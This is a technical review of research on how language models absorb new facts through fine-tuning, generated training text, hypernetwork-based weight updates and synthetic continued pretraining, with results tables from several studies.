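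Some of the questions need only recall. In one item, Andres Patel has run 100 metres in 9.50 seconds, and the question is who is the fastest man over that distance. Other questions need inference. After learning that Puerto Rico has become the 51st US state, the model has to choose the complete list of states with two-word names that don't include "New", "North", "South" or "West". The answer is Rhode Island and Puerto Rico. A mathematics item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) × y, and the model has to find the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28.

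Park and colleagues tested six Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The two smallest often failed even with the news in the prompt. The other four, with 3 billion parameters or more, did well with the news in the prompt but poorly after plain fine-tuning.

The researchers then had each model write its own training text with the news in its context, an approach they call System-2 fine-tuning after the psychological term for slow, deliberate thought. They compared paraphrases of the news, paragraphs about its implications, and question-answer pairs. For the pairs, the model wrote questions about the news, then answered them in a separate conversation that also contained the news. Each method produced 1,024 training examples per news item.

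Training on question-answer pairs worked best across model sizes and subjects. In mathematics and programming, it brought the larger models close to the accuracy they had with the news in the prompt. The gains were smaller in the other three subjects, and a considerable gap remained. In the 14-billion-parameter model, training on implications also helped substantially, but training on paraphrases helped little.

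The test prompt tells the model to write its reasoning before choosing a letter, both after fine-tuning and when the news is in the prompt, so these aren't direct answers. The models in the spouse experiment could usually combine facts in writing, but they had trained on examples of such reasoning. Plain fine-tuning on the news didn't teach the Qwen models to bring it up while reasoning about a question.

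Sometimes the models' reasoning led them to reject the new fact. After the 32-billion-parameter model had trained on an item about "ai", a new way of merging files in the programming tool Git, it reasoned that "ai" was not a valid name and chose the wrong answer. In the distillation experiments, Qwen3-32B rejected an invented marriage in much the same way.

Plain fine-tuning presumably also scored low because the model stopped giving its answers in the required form, perhaps after training on the same few sentences thousands of times. Park and colleagues report each training run at the point where it did best on the questions. After one or four passes through the data, however, plain fine-tuning almost always scored zero. Guessing would score 25%, so a model that had merely failed to learn the news would still get some answers right. The comparison therefore mixes two benefits of varied training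 text, which teaches the model more about the news and does less damage to its ability to answer questions at all.

### Why question-answer pairs did best

Park and colleagues don't isolate the reason, but their samples of generated text suggest several. One is that the "implications" are rarely logical consequences. For example, one item defines the "logdiff" of x and y as log(|x − y| + 1). When prompted for its implications, a model wrote that the operation could make machine-learning algorithms more stable and help with portfolio optimization. When prompted to write a question, a model wrote one about which values logdiff can take, then correctly derived that they are all the non-negative numbers. Only the second text gives practice in using the definition.

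The training format also differs. Paraphrases and implications follow a general request, such as "Tell me more about" the topic, while the pairs follow a specific question, as in the test. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) gives a reason to expect this to matter. Its experiments train a model on facts using certain forms of request, then teach it new facts. The earlier forms affect how the model can retrieve the new facts, even if the earlier facts were false or concerned a different relation. So a model may need practice with a kind of question as well as knowledge of the answer.

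Finally, the written answers contain reasoning. The model was instructed to act as if it already knew the news, reason step by step, and then give a final answer. A typical answer recalls the relevant part of the news and applies it to the question. A model trained on such answers can do the same in the test, where it may also write out its reasoning. This could explain why mathematics and programming benefited most, since someone who remembers the definition of addiplication and writes it down can then calculate the answer for any two numbers.

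It also affects what we can conclude about stored consequences. The models wrote their training questions without seeing the test, but Park and colleagues don't report checking whether the two overlapped. With 1,024 examples about a news item of one or two sentences, some overlap is very likely. One generated question asked how far an invented star is from Earth, a figure that the news states. The model may well have trained on a reworded version of a test question about who holds a record. Overlap is less likely for the arithmetic questions, because a generated example would have to use the same numbers. But success on those questions shows that a model can recall a definition and then work from what it has written, not that it combined anything in a direct answer.

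The quality of the generated text only partly explains why larger models do better. Park and colleagues trained every model on the pairs written by every other model, and found that training succeeded only when both the model writing the pairs and the model trained on them were capable enough. Pairs from a very good writer couldn't make up for a weak learner, but strong models trained on a weaker model's pairs could still do better than the weaker model.

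### When the fact comes before its consequence

Park and colleagues found that models learned almost nothing from the question-answer pairs when each training example began with the news, even though the model had written the pairs with the news in view. The same thing happened with paraphrases and implications, and in every size of model they tested. They call the effect contextual shadowing.

The cause is probably the training loss. If the news is already in the example, the model can predict the answer from it, so there is little left to correct. Training pushes up the right word's score in proportion to one minus that word's probability. Suppose the model gives "28" a probability of 0.02 when asked for the addiplication of 3 and 4 without the definition, and 0.99 with it. The push is then 0.98 without the definition and 0.01 with it, or about a hundred times weaker. The weaker push also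 trains the wrong skill, because the model learns to answer with the definition in view.

Lampinen and colleagues give essentially the same explanation for sentence splitting. Context distillation avoids the problem because the student has to predict the answer without the text.

Park and colleagues suggest that contextual shadowing could also affect ordinary training on textbooks and scientific papers, which usually define a term before applying it. A model could then become good at applying definitions it has just read without learning to recall them later. They didn't test this on real documents, and most important terms appear in many places, sometimes without a definition beforehand. The practical advice for anyone preparing a small collection is to put a fact and its consequences in separate training examples. But models failed to connect the facts about Russ and Hay when those were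 in separate examples, so the separate example has to state the whole conclusion and not just one of its premises.

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at using the news when it is put back in the prompt. Park and colleagues saw this in most of their training runs, with every kind of training text, and named it the curse of overexposure. In one 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on questions about world events rose without the news in the prompt but fell with it. Longer training often reversed the loss, but they couldn't identify what caused it. Wang and colleagues found a similar decline after on-policy distillation, when they put the instructions that student models had absorbed back in the prompt. Because the two results come from different methods and kinds of text, it is less likely that either is a quirk of one experiment.

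### Facts whose consequences nobody wrote out

The successes with augmentation do not show whether the model learned to draw inferences or memorized the ones in its training text. For reversals, memorization is the likely explanation, because the local prompt elicits the same kind of sentence that the test scores.

In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on two hierarchies of invented facts, but added written-out inferences for only one. On that hierarchy, the augmentation improved reversals that the model couldn't work out by another route. On the other, it gave no measurable improvement over plain fine-tuning on any kind of question. They conclude that the gain most likely came from test questions that the augmentation had reproduced exactly in the training text.

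In the experiments on cities and animals, written-out consequences helped models with new people, but those people lived in cities that the models had already linked to animals. The model had no such links to draw on in the second hierarchy.

Chaudhry and colleagues also made the test harder by requiring the model to list every correct answer to a question. The earlier test only required it to rank one correct answer above a few wrong ones. On the harder test, fine-tuning gave poor results even with augmentation, and the researchers had to add reinforcement learning that rewarded correct lists before the results compared respectably with having the text in the prompt. The high scores of 2025 are therefore partly due to lenient scoring. *The Future of Facts* (2026) finds that models become able to recognize a fact and to recall it at different points in training, which supports treating ranking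 and listing tests separately. Park and colleagues had avoided probability scoring for a related reason, arguing that it can measure how familiar a string of words is.

Chaudhry and colleagues mainly propose training the model to reason about what it has learned. After fine-tuning on the facts, the model is trained on examples of useful reasoning written by another model, which include recalling related facts, self-questioning and checking possible answers. Reinforcement learning then rewards reasoning that ends in a correct answer. On syllogisms, the resulting model did about as well as one with all the documents in its prompt. It did nearly as well on the second hierarchy, although none of its reasoning training used that hierarchy's facts.

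The skill of reasoning from stored facts carried over to new facts, but the written-out inferences didn't. The skill depends on the model writing out its reasoning, and it doesn't change the answers the model gives directly.

Reversals remained difficult even when the model could write before answering. It couldn't recall a name directly from its description, but it could propose names and check each one by recalling the description that went with it, since it had learned the facts in that direction. This raised its scores well above chance. However, it often made mistakes in checking, and its scores stayed far below those with the documents in the prompt. The researchers had also made this strategy easier by training the model to produce random names from the dataset.

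Some training methods appear to link a fact to its reversal without writing the reversal out. In one, the model sees a sentence with words blanked out, followed by the complete sentence, and learns to predict the complete version. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested two methods of this type on several reversal datasets, including the nonsense comparisons and the invented celebrities.

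| Dataset | BERT, trained to fill blanks | Gemma 3, trained on blanked and complete sentences | Either, if training never blanks out the first name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows that the model can name Daphne Barrington from her film only if it has practised filling in her name when given the film. This trains the reverse direction, even though the word order of the sentence stays the same.

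Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the models' internal states for a fact and its reversal. In both kinds of model, the two states were far apart, and a classifier couldn't find a consistent step from one to the other. The models seem to have stored the fact and its reversal separately, instead of as one fact they could use in either direction. The classifier could only detect linear relationships, so a more complicated link may exist.

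### Information that is only latent in the training text

In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) regard these failures as examples of a general pattern. The term comes from early experiments with rats. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but if they returned hungry, they went straight to the food, so they had learned where it was before they had any use for it. Lampinen and colleagues argue that language models, by contrast, mostly learn what helps them predict the text in front of them, and later use it only when a question provides a similar cue.

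One experiment trained small transformers from scratch on text covering 20,000 facts about 1,000 invented entities. The text stated 19,800 of the facts in both directions and the other 200 in only one. The models could reverse a new fact when it was in the prompt, but they scored close to zero on the 200 reversals missing from the training text. This is strong evidence against the idea that enough written-out consequences will eventually teach a model to supply the rest, at least for reversals and in models of this size.

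The same thing happened with codes. Each of 4,096 codebooks matched 40 input symbols to output symbols. For some codebooks, the training text included the full definition but never used certain symbols in an encoded message. The models could recite those definitions, and could encode the unused symbols when the definition was in the prompt. Without it, they failed almost completely, even though encoding a symbol only requires looking up an entry they could recite.

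On a larger version of the animal hierarchy, plain training did fairly well on the held-out inferences when related entities shared many properties. Accuracy dropped when the researchers chose wrong answers from the same branch of the hierarchy, so that association no longer helped. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues suspect that association also explains some apparent successes elsewhere. In an earlier experiment, models learned from separate documents that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When asked to respond as Latent AI's chatbot, they sometimes answered in German. The models might have done this just by associating the company with the chatbot and the chatbot with German, and success rates in such experiments are usually low.

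Their own remedy is to put the relevant training document back in the prompt, which let the small models solve both the reversals and the codes. But the experiment didn't test the hard part, finding a relevant document, because the researchers always supplied one along with some irrelevant ones. The models also had to learn how to use such documents. When the training text had no examples of a fact and its reversal side by side, accuracy on the missing reversals was only about 12%, even with the right document in the prompt.

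Augmentation avoids the search, but someone has to decide in advance which consequences to write out. This was easy for the nonsense comparisons because each sentence has one obvious reversal. But few people writing out the consequences of a new US state would think to include a list of states with two-word names.

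## Can the update itself be trained to carry consequences?

All the methods so far change the training text. For each new fact, a person or a model has to write out consequences, or at least questions that bring them up. One alternative is to keep the fact as a single sentence and train the procedure that turns it into a weight change. Researchers would do this training once, on facts whose consequences they already know. If the procedure learned a general way of storing facts, researchers could apply it to a new fact, and the model could answer questions that nobody had written down.

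### Writing one association into the weights

The best-known editing methods, ROME (2022) and its successor MEMIT (2023), don't train the update to carry consequences. They calculate a weight change that links one subject to one new answer, treating a weight matrix as a kind of lookup table. When the model processes the last word of "the Eiffel Tower", it produces a vector k that represents the tower. The matrix W turns this into another vector, Wk, which carries some of the model's stored information about the tower. To change the tower's location to Rome, the method searches for a vector v that would make "Rome" the likely answer to where the tower is. It then calculates a new matrix W′ for which W′k is v (or close to it), while changing the output for other subjects as little as possible. ROME changes a single matrix, while MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can write many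 facts at once.

The calculation involves one prompt and one answer, so any effect on other questions is a side effect. If someone asks which famous tower is in Rome, the model starts from its vector for Rome, and the method is designed to leave the output for that vector unchanged. The edit is more likely to carry over to a question about the language spoken around the tower, because there the model starts from its vector for the tower. But v only has to make the model produce "Rome", which doesn't guarantee that the model can use Rome in a further step.

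The original tests confirmed this. In *MQuAKE*, the edited models could usually recall the new facts but failed badly on questions that combined them with other facts. Cohen and colleagues found similar failures with RippleEdits, and putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than the editing methods they tried.

### Training the update on questions about consequences

PropMEND, which Liu and colleagues introduced, modifies ordinary fine-tuning. Training a model on a sentence involves computing a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust each weight to lower the penalty on that sentence. Ordinary fine-tuning applies the gradient directly, but PropMEND first passes it through a hypernetwork, a network that produces weights, or changes to weights, for another network.

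Training the hypernetwork takes four steps for each fact:

1. The program computes the gradient of −log p(f), where p(f) is the probability that the language model gives to the whole text f of the new fact.
2. The hypernetwork rewrites the gradient.
3. The program applies the rewritten gradient to a copy of the language model.
4. The copy receives questions that depend on the fact, without the fact in its prompt. The program then adjusts the hypernetwork to make the right answers more probable.

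The program then discards the copy and moves to the next fact, so only the changes to the hypernetwork last. For the fact that Keir Starmer was elected prime minister of the UK, the questions might include "What year was the UK prime minister born?" The program can trace a wrong answer in step 4 back through the weight change to the hypernetwork, because every step in between is differentiable.

Rewriting a whole gradient directly would be expensive. A weight matrix with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has four million entries. But the contribution of each position in the text to the gradient is the product of two vectors, δuᵀ, where u holds the 1,000 numbers that entered the matrix and δ holds the 4,000 numbers that describe how the penalty would change with each output. The hypernetwork therefore only has to turn these 5,000 numbers into new vectors ũ and δ̃. For one position, the updated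 matrix is

W′ = W − α δ̃ũᵀ

where α is a step size that the program also learns. The penalty for training the hypernetwork is

0.1 × [−(1/P) Σ log p′(aᵢ | qᵢ)] + KL(p ‖ p′)

Here p is the original model, p′ is the updated one, and the sum runs over the P questions qᵢ and their answers aᵢ. The second term compares the two models on an unrelated question to discourage changes that affect other subjects.

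MEND, the 2022 method on which PropMEND builds, has the same structure, but the first term of its penalty covers only a paraphrase of the edited question. Its hypernetwork is therefore trained to make an edit hold when the question is reworded, but not to carry the edit through to its consequences. When Liu and colleagues trained a smaller version of PropMEND on paraphrases, its accuracy on questions about consequences fell from 56.7% to 10.6%, barely above the 8.0% that the model scored without any edit.

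Once the hypernetwork is trained, adding a fact takes about two seconds and requires no generated text.

### Results on RippleEdits

Liu and colleagues tested PropMEND on RippleEdits with a one-billion-parameter Llama model that they had first fine-tuned to give short answers, so this is a test of direct answers. The table separates questions whose answer appears in the edited sentence from those whose answer doesn't. The last column covers questions that the edit shouldn't affect and whose answers aren't in the edited sentence.

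| Method | Answer in the edit | Answer not in the edit | Answer should not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11.6% | 9.2% | 27.7% |
| Plain fine-tuning, all weights | 76.0% | 7.8% | 16.0% |
| MEMIT | 17.0% | 12.7% | 24.5% |
| MEND | 64.5% | 8.2% | 23.6% |
| PropMEND | 75.7% | 22.4% | 35.4% |
| Fact in the prompt | 36.7% | 22.4% | 28.7% |

Plain fine-tuning and MEND taught the model to produce the new answer but didn't help with the consequences in the middle column. PropMEND did as well on these as putting the fact in the prompt, but that is a low standard, because the small model got nearly two-thirds of the questions in the first column wrong even with the answer in its prompt. Liu and colleagues also kept questions that depend on obscure facts the model may never have learned, so no update could have brought it close to 100%.

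MEMIT is a rather weak baseline here too. Its 17.0% in the first column suggests that many of the edits failed, in which case they were unlikely to propagate.

A perfect edit would leave the scores in the last column at 27.7%, but PropMEND raised them by almost eight points. The hypernetwork had trained on thousands of RippleEdits questions, and may have learned to make the model better at answering them in general. If so, some of the 13-point improvement in the middle column could also come from this general effect and have little to do with propagation.

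### New entities and new relations

Because of these problems, Liu and colleagues built a second test, Controlled RippleEdit, around facts that models know well. Each item is a short story about an invented person or company and three real entities. Adam Jacobson, for example, was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and retired to China. Each question is about the currency, capital or language of one of these countries, but identifies the country only by its connection to Jacobson.

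They trained the hypernetwork on 4,000 such stories and tested it on new ones. In the easiest test, the invented people and companies were new, but the real entities and the relations had all appeared in training. Other tests used real entities that hadn't appeared, such as Portugal, or relations that hadn't, such as a country's most widespread religion. The language model was a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. The scaled-up version used 30,000 training stories and a hypernetwork with 3.4 billion weights instead of 163 million.

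| Test questions | No edit | Best other update | PropMEND | PropMEND, scaled up | Fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar entities and relations | 8.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 98.5% | 63.1% |
| New entities | 6.8% | 16.1% | 34.7% | 42.2% | 59.4% |
| New relations | 10.5% | 13.9% | 33.3% | 42.9% | 58.6% |
| Both new | 9.1% | 11.2% | 17.7% | 17.8% | 51.9% |

When the entities and relations were familiar, PropMEND worked as well as putting the fact in the prompt. When both were new, it gained only 8.6 points over the unedited model, about a fifth of the gain from the prompt. In the hardest test, the edited model still answered 85.8% of the corresponding single-fact questions, such as those that name the country outright, so ignorance of the real entities doesn't explain the drop.

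Other small models had similar results. Llama models with one and three billion weights scored 18.3% and 19.2% on the hardest test, compared with 76.7% and 69.9% on familiar material.

A shortage of training does not fully explain the problem either. Scaling up made the hypernetwork almost perfect on familiar material and moderately better when either the entities or the relations were new, but it made no difference when both were new. For the one-billion-parameter Llama model, the same change raised the score on the hardest test only from 18.3% to 20.9%.

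One possible explanation is that the hypernetwork does much of the combining itself. Its training stories drew on only 152 real entities, by a count of the published lists, so each appeared about 80 times on average. That is enough repetition for the hypernetwork to learn to turn a gradient from a sentence about the United States into an update that links the new person to the dollar, Washington and English. When asked about Jacobson, the edited model would then recall "dollar" instead of working it out, even though no training text had stated that conclusion about Jacobson.

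This can't fully explain the results, because the hypernetwork had no such practice with Portugal and still did far better than other methods on new entities. It must have learned something about how to connect new people to facts already stored in the language model, at least for relations it had practised. Karmim and colleagues found a similar dependence on practice when they trained models from scratch, although their models did even worse on people who had never appeared in a combination.

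The hardest test is also easier than it could be. Its stories use the same 14 templates as the training stories, so the hypernetwork has already seen the sentence that links the person to the country. It might well score lower on an unfamiliar kind of sentence. The test also counts the giant panda as a new species, although the training list includes the panda.

These questions all combine a new fact with old knowledge, which is easier than combining two new facts. Liu and colleagues also applied only one edit at a time. They suggest that the hypernetwork could train on several updates in sequence, which would allow questions that depend on more than one update. They didn't compare PropMEND with training on written-out consequences, so it isn't clear which does better on the same facts.

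### Rewarding text that makes good training material

A model can also learn to prepare its own training text. Deductive closure training filters out implications that the model judges to be wrong, but it doesn't teach the model to write more useful ones. *Self-Adapting Language Models*, from a team at MIT, introduced SEAL, which rewards the model for writing useful implications. Like PropMEND, SEAL measures usefulness by how well the updated model answers questions. SEAL learns by trial and error because it can't trace a wrong answer back through a choice of words as it could through a calculation.

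For each passage, the model writes five lists of implications. The program fine-tunes a copy of the model on each list, then tests the copy with questions about the passage, without the passage in the prompt. It repeats this three times per list to average out chance and keeps the list that led to the best score. After 50 passages, the model trains on the 50 lists that were kept, as examples of what to write when it sees a passage. The researchers ran two rounds of this.

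They used Qwen2.5-7B, with passages from SQuAD, a widely used reading test, and told the model to answer directly and concisely. The table shows accuracy on 974 questions about 200 passages that weren't used to train the writer. The model learned one passage at a time in the first column and all 200 together in the second.

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
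| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and implications after SEAL training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped. Training on implications the model wrote after SEAL scored 7.3 points higher than training on those it wrote before. SEAL's lead over implications written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, is only about seven questions out of 974 in the first column, which could easily be chance. Its 4.4-point lead with 200 passages is more convincing. The model had only practised writing implications for one passage at a time, so the skill carried over to a larger collection.

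It isn't clear that the model learned to draw better inferences, though. The answers to SQuAD questions are phrases from the passage, such as the estimated number of Muslim volunteers who went to fight in Afghanistan. A list of "implications" can therefore raise the score by restating the passage clearly. The researchers suggest that the model settles on a style of breaking the passage into easily learned facts.

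Their experiments with other prompts support this.

| Instruction to the model | Before SEAL training | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| List several implications | 39.7% | 47.0% |
| Write a long list of implications | 49.3% | 51.8% |
| Write a very long list of implications | 45.0% | 52.1% |
| Rewrite the passage in a few different ways | 49.4% | 55.6% |
| Rewrite the passage as questions and answers | 37.3% | 48.7% |

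Adding the word "long" to the prompt helped more than two rounds of reinforcement learning with the original prompt. Rewriting the passage worked best both before and after training, although a rewrite doesn't have to include any consequences that the original didn't state. Question-answer pairs did worst before training, but Park and colleagues found them the most useful kind of text for their invented news. Many of the questions about that news required inference, and the generated answers included reasoning, so the best format may depend on whether the evaluation tests recall or inference.

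In principle, the same reward could favour inference. If the questions required combining two facts from the passage, the lists that earned the reward would tend to be those that had already combined them. The model would then be learning to predict which conclusions people ask about, and the updated copy might still only be recalling those conclusions. That would be useful, but only for the kinds of question used to calculate the reward.

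The training takes a lot of compute. Each fine-tuning run and its test take 30 to 45 seconds, and a round requires 750 runs, which takes about six hours on two H100 processors. The training also requires passages that come with questions and answers, which most documents don't have. The researchers suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context.

SEAL doesn't prevent forgetting either. When the researchers updated a model on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined, though it didn't collapse. The reward depends only on the current passage, so the model isn't rewarded for writing text that preserves what it learned before. The researchers propose also penalizing drops in accuracy on earlier passages.

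### From a document to a weight change in one pass

Both SEAL and ordinary context distillation run many training steps for every new document. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) instead train a hypernetwork that reads a document and produces an adapter for the language model in one pass. The adapter is a LoRA, or low-rank adapter, which changes a weight matrix W by adding the product of two thin matrices, B and A. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a LoRA of rank 8 needs 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

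Charakorn and colleagues trained the hypernetwork by context distillation, giving the student the hypernetwork's adapter instead of the document. They updated only the hypernetwork and kept the language model fixed. The training data had about 3.2 million documents and passages, with ten generated questions for each ordinary web document, so the hypernetwork had to learn a procedure that works for documents in general.

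With the adapter, Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, achieved 82.5% of the SQuAD score it gets with the passage in its prompt. Producing the adapter took less than a second. On a sample of 100 questions, ordinary distillation reached only 65% of the in-context score after training on 100 generated questions per passage, which took over ten minutes per passage.

On 2WikiMultihopQA, where questions need several facts, the adapted model reached 85.7% of the in-context score. This is weak evidence of inference, because the in-context score was itself only 0.339 on a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with the expected answer. The ratio also includes answers the model could have given without the document. On two other tests with long documents, MultiFieldQA and QASPER, the ratio was only about 50%.

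Long documents raise an interesting possibility. The hypernetwork divides them into pieces of up to 8,000 tokens, processes each piece on its own, and joins the resulting adapters. Mathematically, the combined change to a weight matrix is just the sum of the separate changes:

BA = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + …

If one piece mentions Russ's marriage and another mentions Hay's birthplace, the hypernetwork never processes the two together. The language model would have to combine them when it answers, as in the spouse experiment. A separate score for questions whose facts are split across pieces would be more informative than the average.

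The adapters also interfere with other knowledge. When Charakorn and colleagues made one from the sentence "You are a useful assistant", the model's score on SQuAD questions asked without their passages fell from 0.201 to 0.096. Ordinary distillation of the same sentence did not cause this drop. They suspect the drop occurred because every question in the hypernetwork's training was about the document. Adding unrelated questions to the training data might fix this.

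### Later networks and questions with several steps

*Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu et al., 2026) introduced a larger hypernetwork called CLIK. It produces the weight changes for all layers together, rather than separately for each layer as Doc-to-LoRA does, so the changes to one layer can depend on the changes to another. This seems like a sensible design for combining facts, since a two-hop answer may depend on one layer's output reaching the right place in a later layer.

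They compared CLIK with retrained versions of Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE, another recent hypernetwork. All three used the same language model (Qwen3-4B) and training documents. The table gives F1 scores, which measure how many words an answer shares with the expected one and penalize extra words. They prompted the model to output only the answer.

| Test | No document | Doc-to-LoRA | SHINE | CLIK | Document in the prompt |
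|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 15.1 | 29.6 | 35.2 | 46.3 | 71.1 |
| HotpotQA (several facts) | 20.7 | 15.3 | 22.2 | 28.7 | 65.2 |
| MuSiQue (several facts) | 6.5 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 12.1 | 24.5 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA (several facts) | 15.5 | 10.2 | 18.7 | 29.2 | 47.5 |

CLIK was the best of the three on every test, but it recovered less of the improvement that comes from having the document in the prompt when questions needed several facts. It recovered 56% on SQuAD, compared with 43% on 2WikiMultihopQA, 31% on MuSiQue and 18% on HotpotQA. But it recovered 64% on ROPES, even though that test requires applying background information to a situation.

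Doc-to-LoRA scored no better than the model without any document on the three tests that need several facts. Part of the reason is that it gave long answers despite the instruction to be brief. On SQuAD, its answers contained 79% of the expected words, but only 20% of the words it wrote were expected. A competitor obtained these results by retraining Doc-to-LoRA with a different language model, so they don't directly contradict the better scores that Charakorn and colleagues reported.

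CLIK's advantage doesn't come from size alone. When Zhong and colleagues enlarged the other two hypernetworks to match CLIK's one billion weights, Doc-to-LoRA's performance hardly changed, and SHINE's improved but stayed below CLIK's. Training CLIK did take about 39,000 processor-hours, more than either of the other two.

The adapted model could pass these tests without being able to combine facts itself. CLIK reads the whole document before it writes the adapter, so it may connect two facts at that stage and store the conclusion, much as PropMEND's hypernetwork may store Jacobson's currency. Training on the teacher's answers would encourage this whenever a question needed both facts.

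A smaller version of CLIK generates 1.5 million numbers for each document instead of 21 million and keeps the rest of the adapter the same across documents. Its score was about 5% lower on SQuAD, but 16% to 27% lower on the three tests that need several facts. An adapter large enough to hold a document's facts may therefore still be too small to support questions that connect them.

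## Does generating text about how a corpus's facts connect make a model know the corpus?

A hypernetwork turns a document into a weight change within seconds. Some researchers instead spend a great deal of computing on a small corpus. They use one model to generate hundreds of times as much text from it, then continue ordinary next-word training on that text for the whole of the model that is supposed to learn the material. *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) gave this approach its name.

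They illustrate the idea with mathematics. Models learn linear algebra easily because the web covers it in lecture notes, forum discussions and code as well as in textbooks. A new area of mathematics might exist only in a few textbooks, so a model trained on them would see each idea in only one or two forms. The generated text is meant to supply the missing variety. Deductive closure training is a similar earlier method, but it starts from single statements rather than documents.

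### Writing about entities in pairs and triplets

The method that Yang and colleagues use to generate the text is called EntiGraph. It handles one document at a time, in two steps:

1. A model reads the document and lists its important entities, such as people, places and concepts.
2. For a pair or triplet of entities from the list, the model reads the document again and writes about how those entities relate to each other in it.

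For the linear algebra textbook, one pair might be "vector" and "linear space", and the text would explain that a vector is an element of a linear space. A list of n entities has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triplets, so 30 entities give 435 pairs and 4,060 triplets.

The long list of combinations keeps the text varied. A model that rewrites the same article a hundred times tends to repeat itself, but it can hardly do so when each request names different entities. The method also connects facts from distant parts of a document. If an article mentions Russ's marriage on the first page and Hay's birthplace on the last, a text about Russ and Showing has to connect them through Hay. The model writing the text makes this inference with the article in view, and the conclusion goes into the training text.

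EntiGraph doesn't generate text about how facts in different documents connect, because each prompt contains only one document. Global augmentation does, but it has to fit the whole collection into a prompt.

### The experiment with 265 articles and books

Yang and colleagues tested the method on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset of 265 articles and short books, including science fiction and journalism. The texts average about 5,000 tokens and total 1.3 million. They used GPT-4 Turbo to generate 455 million tokens from these texts, about 350 times the original length. They then trained Llama 3 8B on the generated text for two passes, mixing in general web text to limit forgetting.

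The test had 4,609 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The original questions were written for readers who had the article at hand, so the researchers added the article's title and author to each one. The prompt contained five worked examples, and the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

| Model | Source text in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 39.49% |
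| Llama 3 8B, trained on EntiGraph text | None | 56.22% |
| Llama 3 8B | Retrieved passages | 60.35% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on EntiGraph text | Retrieved passages | 62.60% |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 44.81% |
| GPT-4 | None | 51.30% |
| GPT-3.5 | Whole article | 72.60% |
| GPT-4 | Whole article | 86.09% |

Training raised accuracy by 16.73 points and retrieval by 20.86, so training gave about 80% of the benefit of retrieval. That is impressive for a model answering from its weights alone, but retrieval is a rather low standard here. The search program found the right article for 99.63% of the questions (though not necessarily the right passage), and Llama still got about 40% of them wrong. GPT-4's score when given the whole article shows that a stronger model can find most of the answers there.

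Training and retrieval together did only 2.25 points better than retrieval alone. Still, the trained model could use the retrieved passages without an overall loss, whereas Park and colleagues often found that fine-tuned models did worse when given the source text.

Training on the original articles made the model less accurate than it was before, even after the researchers tuned the number of passes and the share of general text. They suggest that heavy training on such narrow text damaged the model's general grasp of English, and that each fact appeared in too few forms for the model to learn it well.

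They also tried paraphrases, using separate prompts for easy, medium and hard rewrites. Accuracy rose much more slowly than with EntiGraph, so they stopped at 38 million tokens. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well 455 million tokens of paraphrases would have worked.

EntiGraph's advantage over paraphrases seems to come from discussing together facts that the source states separately. It probably doesn't come from different wording, because both methods rarely copy the source. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a doctoral thesis that extends the original paper, measured how often the generated text repeats four-token sequences from the source. The rate was 3.66% for EntiGraph and 3.04% for paraphrases.

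### What the scores show about inference

The model could use a chain of thought on every question, so it could combine facts in writing, as the models in the spouse experiment did. The improvement to 56.22% shows that training made the articles' content available from the weights, but not that the model can combine facts without writing out the steps.

The same applies to an example from a version of the model that the researchers had also trained to follow instructions. They asked it to compare what the journalist David Plotz had written about American dentistry with what he had written about the film *Fight Club*. The model wrote a comparison, though these were separate articles and EntiGraph had never generated a text about both. It could have written it by recalling the articles in turn.

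Summaries written by the model trained on EntiGraph text are broader evidence that it had learned the articles. The researchers gave each model only an article's title and author, asked for a summary, and used GPT-4 to check each claim. When they asked for more detail, a model trained on the raw articles mostly added false claims, while the EntiGraph model added more of the articles' important points and only a few more false claims.

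GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger model than Llama 3 8B, wrote the training text, so Llama might have absorbed GPT-4's existing knowledge of these articles. This can't explain the whole improvement, because Llama scored almost five points higher than GPT-4 did without the articles. But GPT-4 could also have drawn inferences from the articles that Llama could not have.

Yang tested this by having Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write the text instead. The method still worked, but accuracy was lower with 334 million tokens of Llama's text than with text from GPT-4 Turbo. As the amount of Llama's text grew, accuracy rose at the same rate as it had with GPT-4 Turbo's text, and it was still rising at the end. It also exceeded GPT-4 Turbo's own score when answering without the articles.

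The thesis also includes a test on transcripts of 15 Coursera lectures in technical subjects such as data science. The transcripts contain only 124,000 tokens. Training on 32 million generated tokens raised accuracy from 48.26% to 53.87%. This gain was smaller than the one on QuALITY, although the questions were harder and some had more than one correct answer.

### Links in a graph

Rewriting a corpus adds no new information, so it isn't obvious why it should help. Yang and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model as an explanation. Each entity is a point in a graph, and each relation that the source states is an arrow from one entity to another. They assume that training is pure memorization, so the trained language model knows exactly the relations that its training text states.

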